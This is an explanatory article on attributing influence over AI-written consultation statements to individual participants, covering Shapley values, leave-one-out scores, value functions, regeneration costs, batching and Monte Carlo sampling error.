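# Measuring participants' influence on AI-written statements in large consultations

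## What does it mean to say a participant influenced an AI-written statement?

A public consultation collects the views of people whom a decision will affect, usually for the council, ministry or other body making it. An official can read and summarise twenty replies in an afternoon, but several thousand take weeks. Since about 2022, researchers and a few public bodies have experimented with using large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write a *collective statement*, a text that expresses the participants' shared or combined view.

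A participant may want to know whether their reply made any difference to the statement. Attribution methods try to answer this with a score for each participant, or for each group of like-minded participants. Many of these methods come from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing a joint result among the people who produced it. A person's score depends heavily on what "made a difference" means, and several sensible definitions give quite different scores.

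### Two kinds of system

Mediators write a statement for a small group. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to find common ground among people who disagree. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Up to five people each write a short paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model uses the paragraphs to draft a batch of candidate statements, such as 32. A second model, the reward model, predicts from each person's paragraph how much that person would agree with each candidate. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each person, then applies a ranked-choice voting rule to the predicted rankings to choose which candidates the participants see. The participants rank those candidates themselves and critique the winner,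 and the system drafts and selects again, taking the critiques into account. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. In the experiments reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), which involved 5,734 participants in total, participants preferred the machine's statements to ones that human mediators wrote.

Polis works at a different scale and began without any machine-written prose. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) explain that participants submit short comments in reply to an open question and vote agree, disagree or pass on the comments of others. Software sorts people with similar votes into opinion groups and lists the comments that win support across groups. A human analyst then needs dozens of hours to write the report. Small and colleagues tested Anthropic's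 Claude on parts of this work, mostly with data from a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which 2,000 of 65,000 residents took part. The town ran a larger exercise in 2025. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports that nearly 8,000 residents contributed 3,940 ideas and weighed in on them over a million times, and that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to turn these contributions into a public report. A how-to guide from Jigsaw describes the software's output as a summary by topic, theme and area of alignment.

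Experiments with the Habermas Machine have used groups of five or fewer. For a thousand residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest forming a hundred virtual tables of ten people, then producing a statement for each table, one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. The amount of text that a model can read at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025, so they do not expect length to remain the obstacle. They are more concerned about checking, since nobody can easily tell whether a statement based on a thousand opinions rests partly on opinions that the model made up.

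### Coalitions, marginal contributions and the Shapley value

The $n$ participants form a set $N$. A *coalition* $S$ is any subset of $N$ whose opinions the model receives, and *regeneration* means running the whole statement-writing process again with only that coalition's opinions as input. A *value function* $v(S)$ scores the resulting statement. Language models usually produce somewhat different text when they run twice on the same input. Because of this *generation noise*, $v(S)$ is best understood as an average over several runs. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025), a study of how to credit parts of a prompt for a model's output, defines its scores this way.

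The *marginal contribution* of participant $i$ to a coalition is the change in score when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. Two measures of influence follow from it. *Leave-one-out influence* looks only at the full group and takes one person away:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, averages the marginal contribution over every order in which the participants could arrive:

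$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Take three residents. A and B both ask for a bus lane, and C asks for longer library hours. Let $v$ count the distinct requests in the statement, and suppose the model faithfully includes whatever its coalition asked for and nothing else. The full statement then scores 2. Without A it still scores 2, since B asked for the bus lane too, and the same goes for removing B. Without C it scores 1. Leave-one-out influence is therefore 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. For the Shapley value, go through the six orders of arrival and write down what each person adds:

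| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Whichever of A and B arrives first brings the bus lane, and each of them is first half the time.

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions (axioms) together. In plain words:

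- Efficiency: the individual values add up to the whole score, here 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.
- Symmetry: two people who would change every coalition's score by the same amount get the same value.
- Null player: somebody who never changes any score gets zero.
- Linearity: if the score is a sum of two scores, say points covered plus readability, a person's value is the sum of their values under each.

Leave-one-out influence meets the symmetry and null-player conditions, as Naudot and colleagues show, but it fails efficiency. In the bus-lane case, the credits add up to 1 when the total to be shared is 2. The credits can also add up to too much, as when two inputs score 0 separately and 1 together, a case Naudot and colleagues give. Removing either input reduces the score to 0, so each gets full credit and the credits total 2. A consultation could easily produce this pattern. For example, one participant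 might be a commuter who wants a bus lane and another a shopkeeper who wants to keep the parking, and the model might propose a rush-hour bus lane only when it has read both of their comments.

The zeros for A and B are the more serious problem in practice, because people in consultations often repeat each other. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, give nearly the same example with documents, where dropping both documents because each scored zero loses everything they had to offer. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contains a milder case from a team of language-model agents. Three roles receive scores of 3, 11 and 0 under the reference calculation, and 0, 8 and 0 under leave-one-out. If every agent is given an identical clone, leave-one-out scores them all at zero, because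 the clone always does the missing agent's work.

Still, leave-one-out influence correctly answers one natural question, which is whether the statement would have been different if A had stayed at home. It would not have been. The Shapley value of 1/2 is an average over imaginary consultations, including some in which only A turned up, so it does not describe any single event. The two measures also rank contributors similarly in some settings. *Agents that Matter* (2026), another study of language-model agents working in teams, found a mean rank correlation of 0.82 between them when the researchers simply removed agents. But large consultations contain duplicates, which should make the two measures diverge.

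The correlation fell to 0.63 when the researchers kept an agent in place and swapped the model behind it. So the definition of "without A" also matters, and in a consultation there is more than one way to define it. A participant in the Habermas Machine supplies a paragraph, and the system predicts a ranking from it. An analyst could drop the paragraph from the drafting step and leave the predicted ranking in the simulated election, or drop both. In Polis, deleting a person's comment also deletes every vote that other people cast on it. Analysts need to state a rule for such cases before anyone can interpret an influence score.

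### What should the value function measure?

The count of distinct requests is a *coverage* score. A statement scores higher when it contains more of the points people raised. Ye and Yoganarasimhan use a related but looser measure, how useful a summary is to its reader, and leave the scoring method open. The scores could come from user ratings, another language model acting as judge, or the time readers spend on the page. Coverage is fairly easy to check against the text, but it doesn't measure whether anybody likes the result.

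*Endorsement* scores measure that directly. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built the predecessor of the Habermas Machine and had participants rate their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale. They trained a reward model to predict such ratings and combined the predictions with a social welfare function, which turns individual scores into one group score. The functions they used range from the average score to the score of the least satisfied member. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, also focus on the least satisfied member, but they measure satisfaction by how probable the statement is under a language model that stands in for that person.

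The choice of welfare function can matter a good deal for attribution, even though Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in people's average or minimum ratings when they changed it. This is because different welfare functions can give the same statements different group scores. If the group score is the lowest individual score, a participant whose opinion raises forty people's scores but leaves the lowest score unchanged counts as having contributed nothing.

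An endorsement score also depends on whose endorsement counts. Suppose $v(S)$ is the average agreement among only the members of $S$. A coalition of one then scores very high, since the model can write exactly what that person thinks, and nearly everyone who joins afterwards lowers the average. Dissenters get negative influence because they disagreed. It seems better to score every statement by the agreement of all $n$ participants, including those whose opinions the model did not see. A dissenter can still score below zero if their opinion pulls the text away from what most people like. This kind of score measures how much a person helps people agree, but a person can strongly influence a text without helping anybody agree.

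In practice a model has to predict most of these ratings, because few participants will rate a long series of regenerated statements. Tessler and colleagues warn that a reward model may make wrong predictions for people who write in non-standard English or in another language, and influence scores based on those predictions would repeat the error. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found a large disagreement between models. They studied a platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users, and compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement. Two language-model judges assessed whether each statement suited an agent's profile and opinion better than a baseline statement did. For statements produced by a single model call with an instruction to be specific, the OpenAI judge preferred the statement to the baseline 26% of the time, and the Anthropic judge did so 87%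 of the time. Two analysts who picked different judges could therefore give the same participant influence scores with opposite signs.

Another option is to score each regenerated statement by its *similarity to the statement actually published*, without judging the quality of either. Naudot and colleagues do this for general prompts. They convert each output to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare it with the embedding of the output from the full input. This has the advantage of tying the score to the text that officials will read. I expect the method to have trouble with fine distinctions, though. Replacing "should" with "could" changes what a council is being asked to do but may barely change the embedding. Random variation also affects the score twice, because the published statement, like the regenerated one, is only one of many that the model could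 have produced from the same input.

### What the model writes when nobody has spoken

Textbook accounts of the Shapley value set $v(\emptyset)$, the value of the empty coalition, to zero: no players, no payoff. Naudot and colleagues decline to do so for language models, because an empty input is still a valid input. Ask a model what the residents of a mid-sized town want, give it no replies at all, and it will produce something plausible about traffic and housing. The efficiency condition then applies to what the participants added to that default text:

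$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

In the example of the three residents, suppose the model's default statement already proposes a bus lane. Then $v(\emptyset) = 1$, and A and B add nothing to any coalition, so their Shapley values are 0 and C's is 1. This is right as a causal claim, since the bus lane would have been there anyway, but A and B asked for it and may find the result hard to accept. Forcing $v(\emptyset)$ to zero is worse, because it credits the model's own contribution to the participants. The values become 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 4/3 for C, which includes 1/3 for a bus lane C never mentioned.

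How much models contribute on their own is hard to say in general. Low and colleagues found that in one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents had written for their users opened with the same words, even though almost all the agents had a substantial profile of their user. Opinions written after an interview on the specific topic resembled each other less. The researchers take this as a hint that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the user's, but they do not claim to have isolated the cause. Their evidence concerns individual opinions, but a model that writes collective statements could also replace participants' views with its own. Blair and Larson make the related complaint that when a system simply prompts a model to be fair, the model selects which parts of people's opinions to elevate, and nobody can inspect how.

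### Repetition and headcount

Ye and Yoganarasimhan want their scores to penalise redundancy, which is sensible for their purpose of paying people whose documents a search engine or a shop summarises. A payment rule that rewarded copies would encourage people to flood the platform with them. Under the Shapley value with a usefulness score, documents with the same information share the credit for it, while a document that alone answers a question earns a lot.

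If a hundred residents ask for the bus lane and only C asks for longer library hours, a coverage score gives each of the hundred 1/100 and gives C 1, so the two requests earn the same total credit. This may suit some consultations. An engineer looking for every hazard at a junction, for example, learns little from the hundredth report of the same blind corner. But Tessler and colleagues list political equality, meaning that everyone's voice or vote counts equally, among the basic goals of democratic deliberation, and a score that shrinks as more people agree with you fits poorly with that goal. A council that wants to know what its residents prefer needs to know that a hundred of them asked for the bus lane.

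Changing the value function fixes this while keeping the Shapley value. Let $v(S)$ be the number of people in the whole consultation whose request appears in the statement. The bus lane is then worth 100, split among its 100 supporters, so each gets 1, the same as C. In the version with three residents, all three get 1. Each bus lane supporter's leave-one-out influence is still zero, because the bus lane would still appear in the statement if any one of them were removed.

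With this repair, a campaign that submits a hundred form letters gets a hundred units of credit, whereas a coverage score would give it one unit to divide. Organisers who want numbers to count therefore have to check that each submission comes from a different person. On Polis, moderators also screen out comments that are too close to existing ones, and the second person to think of a bus lane will often just vote for the first person's comment. Suppose two people write the comment in slightly different words and 98 others only vote for it. If the analyst treats comments as the sole input, the two writers get 50 units each and the voters get nothing. The analyst therefore has to include votes in what a coalition supplies, or the score will again ignore how many people supported the idea.

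An organiser who cares about both variety and numbers can calculate values under both kinds of score. Ye and Yoganarasimhan note that linearity allows these values to be combined in a weighted sum. The weights are a political choice, and publishing them would be wise.

### Influence and representation

*Representation* is how well a statement matches a person's view, whether or not that person's input caused the match. A statement that asks for a bus lane fully represents Resident A, even though removing A would not change a word of it. It can represent someone who never took part just as well. Less commonly, a person influences a statement that represents her poorly. A resident who opposes the bus lane may cause the statement to add a paragraph that answers her objection, and that paragraph may make her dislike the finished text more.

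Bakker and colleagues ran a test that is relevant to both ideas. In groups of five, they generated some statements from only three or four of the opinions, without telling the participants, and then had all five people rate the results. People whose opinions were left out agreed with the statements less than those whose opinions were included, by an average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their ratings of the statements' quality differed by only 0.10 points, with an interval that included zero. The model was therefore using the particular opinions it received, not just writing agreeable prose.

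Half a point is a modest gap, however. In roughly half of the rounds, everyone in the group had started on the same side of the question, so an excluded person often had others to argue their side, much as B does for A. The figure is also an average over many exclusions, so it does not identify which participants influenced the text. A person with a zero gap could be someone the model ignored or someone whose views others in the group also expressed.

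Representation and influence require different evidence. A participant can judge representation by reading the published statement and rating it, which thousands of people can do with little effort. Measuring influence requires a comparison with what the model would have written from other coalitions of participants, so someone has to generate those statements or find a way to estimate their scores.

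## How much regeneration does attribution require?

Computing exact Shapley values requires a score for every coalition. With $n$ participants, each either in or out, there are $2^n$ coalitions. Leaving out the empty one, whose default text takes almost no computation to generate, gives $2^n - 1$. Leave-one-out influence requires only $n + 1$ statements, one from the full group and one for each person removed.

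| Participants | Statements for leave-one-out | Statements for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 255 |
| 30 | 31 | about 1.07 billion |
| 300 | 301 | about $2 \times 10^{90}$ |

Each extra participant roughly doubles the number of statements in the Shapley column. A group of five, the usual size in the Habermas Machine experiments, needs only 31 statements. At 300 participants, the number exceeds that of atoms in the observable universe (roughly $10^{80}$), which is too many to generate even with faster computers.

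An analyst can still do a small part of the Shapley calculation. The analyst puts the 300 participants in a random order and gives the model their opinions one at a time, generating a new statement after each person is added. These 300 statements, plus the default text, provide one marginal contribution for each participant. A single order gives only a rough estimate of the Shapley values, but averaging over more orders reduces the sampling error.

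### Tokens and money

Companies that rent out language models charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose each of the 300 opinions is 100 tokens long, or about 75 words. That is close to what people write in practice, since participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* averaged 65 words. For leave-one-out, the model reads 299 opinions 300 times and the full set once:

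$$300 \times 299 \times 100 + 300 \times 100 = 9{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens.}$$

For one Shapley ordering, it reads one opinion, then two, and so on up to 300:

$$100 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 300) = 100 \times \frac{300 \times 301}{2} = 4{,}515{,}000 \text{ tokens.}$$

The ordering costs half as much because its average coalition is half the size.

In late September 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, its mid-range model. The small GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50, and the flagship GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50. The bills below assume that each statement is 200 tokens long.

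| Model | Leave-one-out, 300 people | One Shapley ordering, 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.93 | $0.48 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $18.60 | $9.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $93.01 | $48.15 |

Nearly all of this cost is for reading, because the statements are much shorter than the opinions. A model that reasons at length before it writes would increase the cost of output. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the same rates as Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 at the same rates as Luna on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so the estimates don't depend much on the choice of company. Both companies also halve the price for jobs that can wait, which suits leave-one-out because none of its runs depends on the result of another.

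At Sol's full price, computing exact Shapley values costs about 70 cents for eight participants, $1,000 for 18 and $5.4 million for 30, roughly doubling with each added participant.

Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. When two prompts begin with the same words, the model can reuse its work on the shared opening, and OpenAI charges a tenth of Sol's usual input price for that part. In a Shapley ordering, each prompt is the previous prompt with one opinion added at the end, so only 30,000 of the 4.5 million tokens are new and the input cost falls from about $9 to about $1. Leave-one-out saves proportionally less, from $18 to about $10, because the model has to reprocess everything after the removed opinion. To get the discount, the analyst has to list the opinions in the same order in every prompt. If opinions near the start or end of a prompt have more effect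 on the output, a person's place in the list will affect their score. Shuffling the list for each run avoids this but loses most of the discount.

Leave-one-out becomes expensive as consultations grow. With 3,000 participants instead of 300, there are ten times as many runs and each run reads ten times as many opinions, so the total rises a hundredfold to 900 million tokens. Each prompt is about 300,000 tokens long, and according to OpenAI's page on its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, the input price doubles for prompts above 272,000 tokens. Together, the extra tokens and the higher price raise the input bill on that model from $90 to $18,000. Anthropic charges Sonnet 5.5's normal rate for prompts of up to a million tokens, so the same job costs $1,800.

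### What a full mediation process adds

These figures assume that the model reads the opinions once and writes one statement. The Habermas Machine does much more, because it also simulates elections among candidate statements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes a version in which each election chose one statement from 16 candidates. Participants in the main experiments chose among several statements, so the system repeated this procedure for each one, and again for the revised versions.

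The ranking step takes the most input. A single run with 300 participants and 16 candidates requires 4,800 predictions, each of which takes a person's opinion and a candidate as input to the reward model. The analyst then has to score each winning statement. If the score is the average predicted agreement of all 300 participants, including the person removed, leave-one-out needs another 90,300 predictions. The table gives the input for one statement per run in the first round, with Sol writing and Luna predicting.

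| Step | Input tokens, leave-one-out | Input cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write 16 candidates per run | 144 million | $288 |
| Predict each member's ranking of the 16 | 432 million | $43 |
| Predict all 300 people's agreement with each winner | 27 million | $3 |

Including output, the total is about $345, compared with $18.60 for the simple process. Using a cheap model for the predictions is realistic, since the Habermas Machine's reward model had 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the model that wrote the statements had 70 billion. The 16 candidates also share a prompt, so the discount for reused text can reduce the $288 to about $50.

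Further repetition multiplies the total cost. If participants choose among four statements, the first round costs about $1,400. Running each coalition ten times to average out generation noise brings that to about $14,000. The second round costs more than the first because the model reads everyone's critiques as well as their opinions. A cheaper value function that compares each statement's embedding with that of the published text would save only the $3 in the last row.

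If an analyst skipped the candidates and the election and asked the model for one statement per coalition, the scores would describe a different system. A point that appears in a typical draft may be missing from the statement that wins the election, and a participant whose predicted ranking decides a close election has influence that scores from single drafts would not reflect.

### Reusing partial summaries

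A different design for the consultation itself can make attribution cheaper. Divide the 300 opinions into 15 batches of 20, have the model summarise each batch in 200 tokens, and have it merge the 15 summaries into the collective statement. Removing one person now changes one batch summary and the merge, and the analyst can reuse the other 14 summaries. For each person removed, the model reads 19 opinions and 15 summaries:

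$$19 \times 100 + 15 \times 200 = 4{,}900 \text{ tokens.}$$

Three hundred removals take 1.47 million tokens and the original run takes 33,000, for a total of about 1.5 million instead of 9 million. The cost falls by a slightly smaller proportion, from $18.60 to $4.24 on Sol, because the model writes two texts per removal instead of one.

The saving grows with the size of the consultation. Smaller batches leave more summaries to merge, while larger batches take more tokens to summarise again. With these lengths, the best batch size is about $\sqrt{2n}$, or 24 for 300 people. The number of tokens needed for leave-one-out then grows roughly as $n^{1.5}$ instead of $n^2$. For 3,000 people, it is about 46 million instead of 900 million. Adding more layers reduces it further. In the scheme that Tessler and colleagues propose for 1,000 residents, removing one resident would change the statement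 of one ten-person table, the statement of one cluster of ten tables, and the final text. If every statement is 200 tokens long, leave-one-out takes about 5 million tokens, compared with 100 million for a process that reads all 1,000 opinions at once.

When Small and colleagues asked Claude to find topics in Polis comments in 2023, the model could handle only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so they had to process the comments in batches and merge the results. Current models can read 300 opinions at once, so organisers can now choose whether to batch. They have to choose before the consultation, because if the published statement came from a model that read everything at once, scores from a batched process describe the influence people would have had on a different statement.

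Batching also makes a person's influence depend on who else is in their batch. Suppose a summary has room only for requests made by at least three of the 20 people in its batch, and the final statement includes every request that reaches a summary. Three residents want longer library hours. If all three are in the same batch, the request appears in the final statement, and removing any one of them deletes it, so under a coverage score each has a leave-one-out influence of 1. If they are split across batches, the request never appears and each scores 0, even though they wrote the same words. When the assignment is random, the chance that all three share a batch is about 0.4%, so a request shared by a small minority will usually be dropped at the first stage.

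Real summaries have no such strict threshold, but any summary a tenth the length of its source leaves things out. Organisers could batch people with similar views together, which protects the library request but lets whoever forms the batches shape the statement. They could also repeat the analysis over several random assignments and average the scores, but each assignment takes another 1.5 million tokens, so six of them eliminate the saving. The average also measures how much influence a person's opinion tends to have under this process, rather than its influence on the statement the council will read, which came from one assignment.

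### Human replies to a draft that nobody saw

More computing doesn't help with consultations in which people respond to a draft. Suppose a baker is the only resident to mention delivery vans, and the first draft therefore proposes loading bays along the high street. Another resident objects that the bays would block the pavement in the afternoon, so the revised statement limits them to mornings. To measure the baker's influence, the analyst removes his opinion and generates a first draft without loading bays. To revise that draft, the analyst would need critiques of it from the other participants, who never saw it.

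Asking participants to criticise the alternative drafts would take too long. For leave-one-out with 300 participants, each person would have to criticise 299 drafts, which would take about 25 hours at five minutes each. Their answers would also differ from the ones they would have given at the time, because they have since read the group's statements and their earlier opinions can't be restored. In the experiments reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, participants said in 30% of rounds that their view had moved closer to the group's.

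The approach that requires the least computation is to keep the critiques fixed. The analyst deletes everything the baker wrote and gives the model the other participants' opinions and their actual critiques. The prompt still contains the complaint about loading bays in the afternoon, so the model may well write about loading bays, and the baker's measured influence is then close to zero. If the analyst also keeps the original first draft in the prompt, as the Habermas Machine does when it revises, the prompt contains the baker's idea in full. This approach therefore measures only what a person's own words add to the revision when the rest of the conversation stays the same. It misses the influence a person has by giving others something to react to. If the analyst instead replaces the first draft with one generated without the baker's input, the critiques refer to sentences that the new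 draft does not contain.

Keeping the other participants' critiques fixed is still valid if the analyst only wants to know what would have changed had the baker written his opinion but never replied to the draft. Habermas Machine participants write their critiques in private, so nobody else's critique depended on his. The analyst can delete his critique, keep everything else, and regenerate the revised statement. This works only for the last round of critiques, because other people would have responded to whatever his earlier critiques changed.

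Another response is to *use only the first round*. Participants write their opinions before they see any draft, so removing one person doesn't change the others' opinions, and the comparison needs no invented replies. The baker gets full credit for the loading bays. However, the scores measure influence on the first draft, and officials will read the revised one. In three groups of experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time. In a further experiment with 245 people, groups ranked revisions that used the critiques above revisions written without them, so the critiques had an effect. They also gave minority opinions more weight. Using text embeddings, the researchers estimated this weight at 0.29 in the initial statements, the same as the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. An analysis that stops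 at the first draft will therefore tend to understate the influence of people who disagreed with the majority.

First-round analysis is also harder to apply to Polis, where people can read and vote on others' comments before they write their own. If the baker had stayed away, somebody else might never have written their comment about parking. Organisers can get a first round free of this influence only if they collect each person's opinion before showing them anyone else's.

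The remaining option is to *simulate new critiques*. A language model receives each remaining participant's opinion and predicts how that person would have criticised the draft without loading bays. The baker can receive credit for both the loading bays and the argument about when to allow them, because removing him removes both. If the predictions are accurate, the scores measure his total influence on the revised statement, including his influence through other people's critiques; otherwise, they measure his influence on simulated residents who respond differently from the real ones.

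Simulated critiques could be too alike, judging by the sameness that Low and colleagues found among opinions written by AI agents. Opinions based only on a stored profile of the user had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation, on a scale where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.649 for the 33 opinions written after an interview on the topic. Longer profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. If simulated critiques were too alike, they would tend to leave out objections that only one person would have raised, such as the one about the pavement. The evidence is indirect, because an analyst simulating critiques would have something the person wrote on the topic, which should help.

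Simulation is also much more expensive than the other two responses. Leave-one-out requires 89,700 simulated critiques. If each is 100 tokens long and the model reads 400 tokens to write it (the draft, the person's opinion and their real critique of the original draft), the critiques cost about $160 on Sol, not counting the revisions.

An analyst can test the simulator before relying on it. Participants' real critiques of the original draft are on record, so the analyst can have the simulator predict them from the opinions alone and compare the predictions with what people wrote. A more direct test is to revise the original draft twice, once with the real critiques and once with the simulated ones. If these revisions differ from each other more than two revisions made with the real critiques do, the simulator is changing the statement, and influence scores that rely on it will include its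 errors.

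## How accurate is Monte Carlo sampling with hundreds of participants?

*Monte Carlo Shapley* estimates each person's Shapley value by averaging their marginal contributions over many random orders of the participants. With 300 participants, each order requires generating 300 statements. The number of orders an analyst needs depends on the precision they want and how much a person's contribution varies between orders.

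### Averaging over random orders

The procedure has five steps:

1. Score the default text that the model writes without any opinions.
2. Put the participants in a random order, with every order equally likely.
3. Add their opinions one at a time, generating and scoring a statement after each.
4. For each person, record the score just after their opinion went in minus the score just before.
5. Repeat with new random orders, then average each person's recorded changes.

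The Shapley value is a participant's average contribution over all possible orders, so their contribution in one randomly drawn order equals it on average. The mean of $m$ such contributions does too, which makes it an unbiased estimate, although any single estimate may be too high or too low.

If a person's contributions have standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of those contributions over $m$ sampled orders has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. In the example of the three residents, A adds 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the other half, so A's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.5. After 100 sampled orders, the standard error is 0.05, and A's estimate will usually lie between 0.4 and 0.6. C adds 1 in every order, so a single order gives C's exact value.

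The changes within one order always add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, because every score in between is added once and subtracted once. Sampling error can therefore shift credit between participants, but it can't change the total.

Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley used random sampling to study the US Electoral College in RAND's *Values of Large Games, IV* (1960). In *Values of Large Games, VI* (1962), they calculated the values for the 51-player game exactly and confirmed that the system favours larger states. Because a coalition of states wins or loses on its total electoral votes, they could count coalitions by total instead of examining each one, but this shortcut isn't available for an AI-written statement.

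Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, developed sampling into a method for cooperative games in general. They estimated its error with the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, objected that the theorem is exact only in the limit of infinitely many draws, so with a finite number of draws from an unknown distribution, the error estimate could be wrong by an unknown amount.

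Consultations can produce the kind of distribution that causes this problem. Suppose all 300 participants ask for the same bus lane and the score is 1 if the statement includes it. Whoever comes first in an order gets the whole point, so each person contributes 1 in one order out of 300 and 0 in the rest. After 50 orders, about 85% of the participants will have only zeros. An analyst who calculates standard errors for these participants will get zero, although all of their influence estimates are wrong.

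### How many orders do 300 people need?

Maleki and colleagues instead used inequalities that hold for any number of orders. Hoeffding's inequality requires only the range $r$ of a person's marginal contributions, meaning the largest possible contribution minus the smallest. For one person, $r^2 \ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ orders keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. To cover all $n$ participants at once, the analyst allows each of them a failure probability of only $\delta/n$, the step behind a similar bound in Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. This gives

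$$m \ge \frac{r^2 \ln(2n/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Suppose the full statement scores 1 and the default text scores 0. The average Shapley value among 300 people is then 1/300, or about 0.0033, so an error of 0.001 is 30% of that average. With $n = 300$, $r = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the formula gives about 4.7 million orders of participants, or 1.4 billion statements. Generating these statements at the full price of GPT-6 Sol would cost about $45 million.

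The number of orders is high mainly because the allowed error is small. Covering every participant adds little, since one person alone would need 1.8 million orders. Allowing an error of 0.01 would reduce the number to 47,000, but that error is three times the average value. The calculation also assumes that adding an opinion never lowers the score. If the score measures endorsement from 0 to 1, a dissenter can lower it, so contributions could run from −1 to 1. This doubles the range and raises the number of orders to about 19 million.

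Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which a person's contribution is 0 in half of the orders and 1 in the other half. Three hundred people can't all be like that if their values add up to 1. If adding an opinion never lowers the score, the contribution of a person with the average value has a standard deviation of at most 0.058. It reaches that maximum in the consultation where everybody wants the bus lane.

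Estimating the number of samples from the variance gives a much smaller figure. If each person's marginal contributions had an illustrative standard deviation of 0.02, a standard error of 0.0005 would take $(0.02/0.0005)^2 = 1{,}600$ orders, or 480,000 statements for 300 participants. Each estimate would then have a 95% chance of being within about 0.001 of the true value, so about 15 of the 300 estimates would still fall outside that margin.

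The table shows how much sampling is needed for a 95% probability that all 300 estimates are within 0.001 of their true values. Chebyshev's inequality, which Maleki and colleagues also used, requires only the variance. Bernstein's inequality also requires the range.

| Method | Information used | Orders | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | range of 1 | 4.7 million | 1.4 billion |
| Chebyshev | standard deviation of 0.02 | 2.4 million | 720 million |
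| Bernstein | both | 13,800 | 4.1 million |
| Normal approximation | standard deviation of 0.02 | 5,700 | 1.7 million |

Bernstein's figure is guaranteed only if the standard deviation is 0.02. A pilot run can underestimate the standard deviation, as the bus-lane case shows.

*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) examines how large contributions should be when a group pools its data and the score depends smoothly on the pool's average make-up. Someone who joins $k$ others shifts that average by roughly $1/k$, so their marginal contribution shrinks at the same rate. Averaging over all coalition sizes gives a Shapley value proportional to $\log(n)/n$ for $n$ participants.

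Suppose the first person in a consultation raises the score by 0.3, and anyone who joins $k$ others raises it by $0.11/k$. With 300 people, the total is about 1. Each person's Shapley value is 0.0033 and the standard deviation of their contributions is 0.019, so the assumed 0.02 is at least plausible for this kind of score.

Tamine and colleagues' smoothness assumption suits a score that tracks the balance of opinion, but it suits a coverage score less well. For example, if only one resident wants longer library hours, that resident raises the coverage score by the same amount whether they join second or last.

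### Generation noise

The calculations so far treat each coalition's score as fixed. Suppose instead that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. A marginal contribution is the difference between two scores, so it picks up noise from both, and its variance becomes

$$0.02^2 + 2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0054.$$

A standard error of 0.0005 now takes about 21,600 orders, or 6.5 million statements. Noise accounts for 93% of the variance.

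For the same budget, sampling new orders is better than running every coalition ten times and averaging the scores, because new orders average out both the noise and the differences between orders. The estimates stay unbiased with one run per coalition, since $v(S)$ is defined as the average score over runs.

Noise makes the measurements late in each order almost uninformative. In the consultation above, the 200th person raises the score by about 0.0006, while the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.07. If the 200th statement scores well by chance, the 200th person gets undeserved credit and the 201st loses the same amount.

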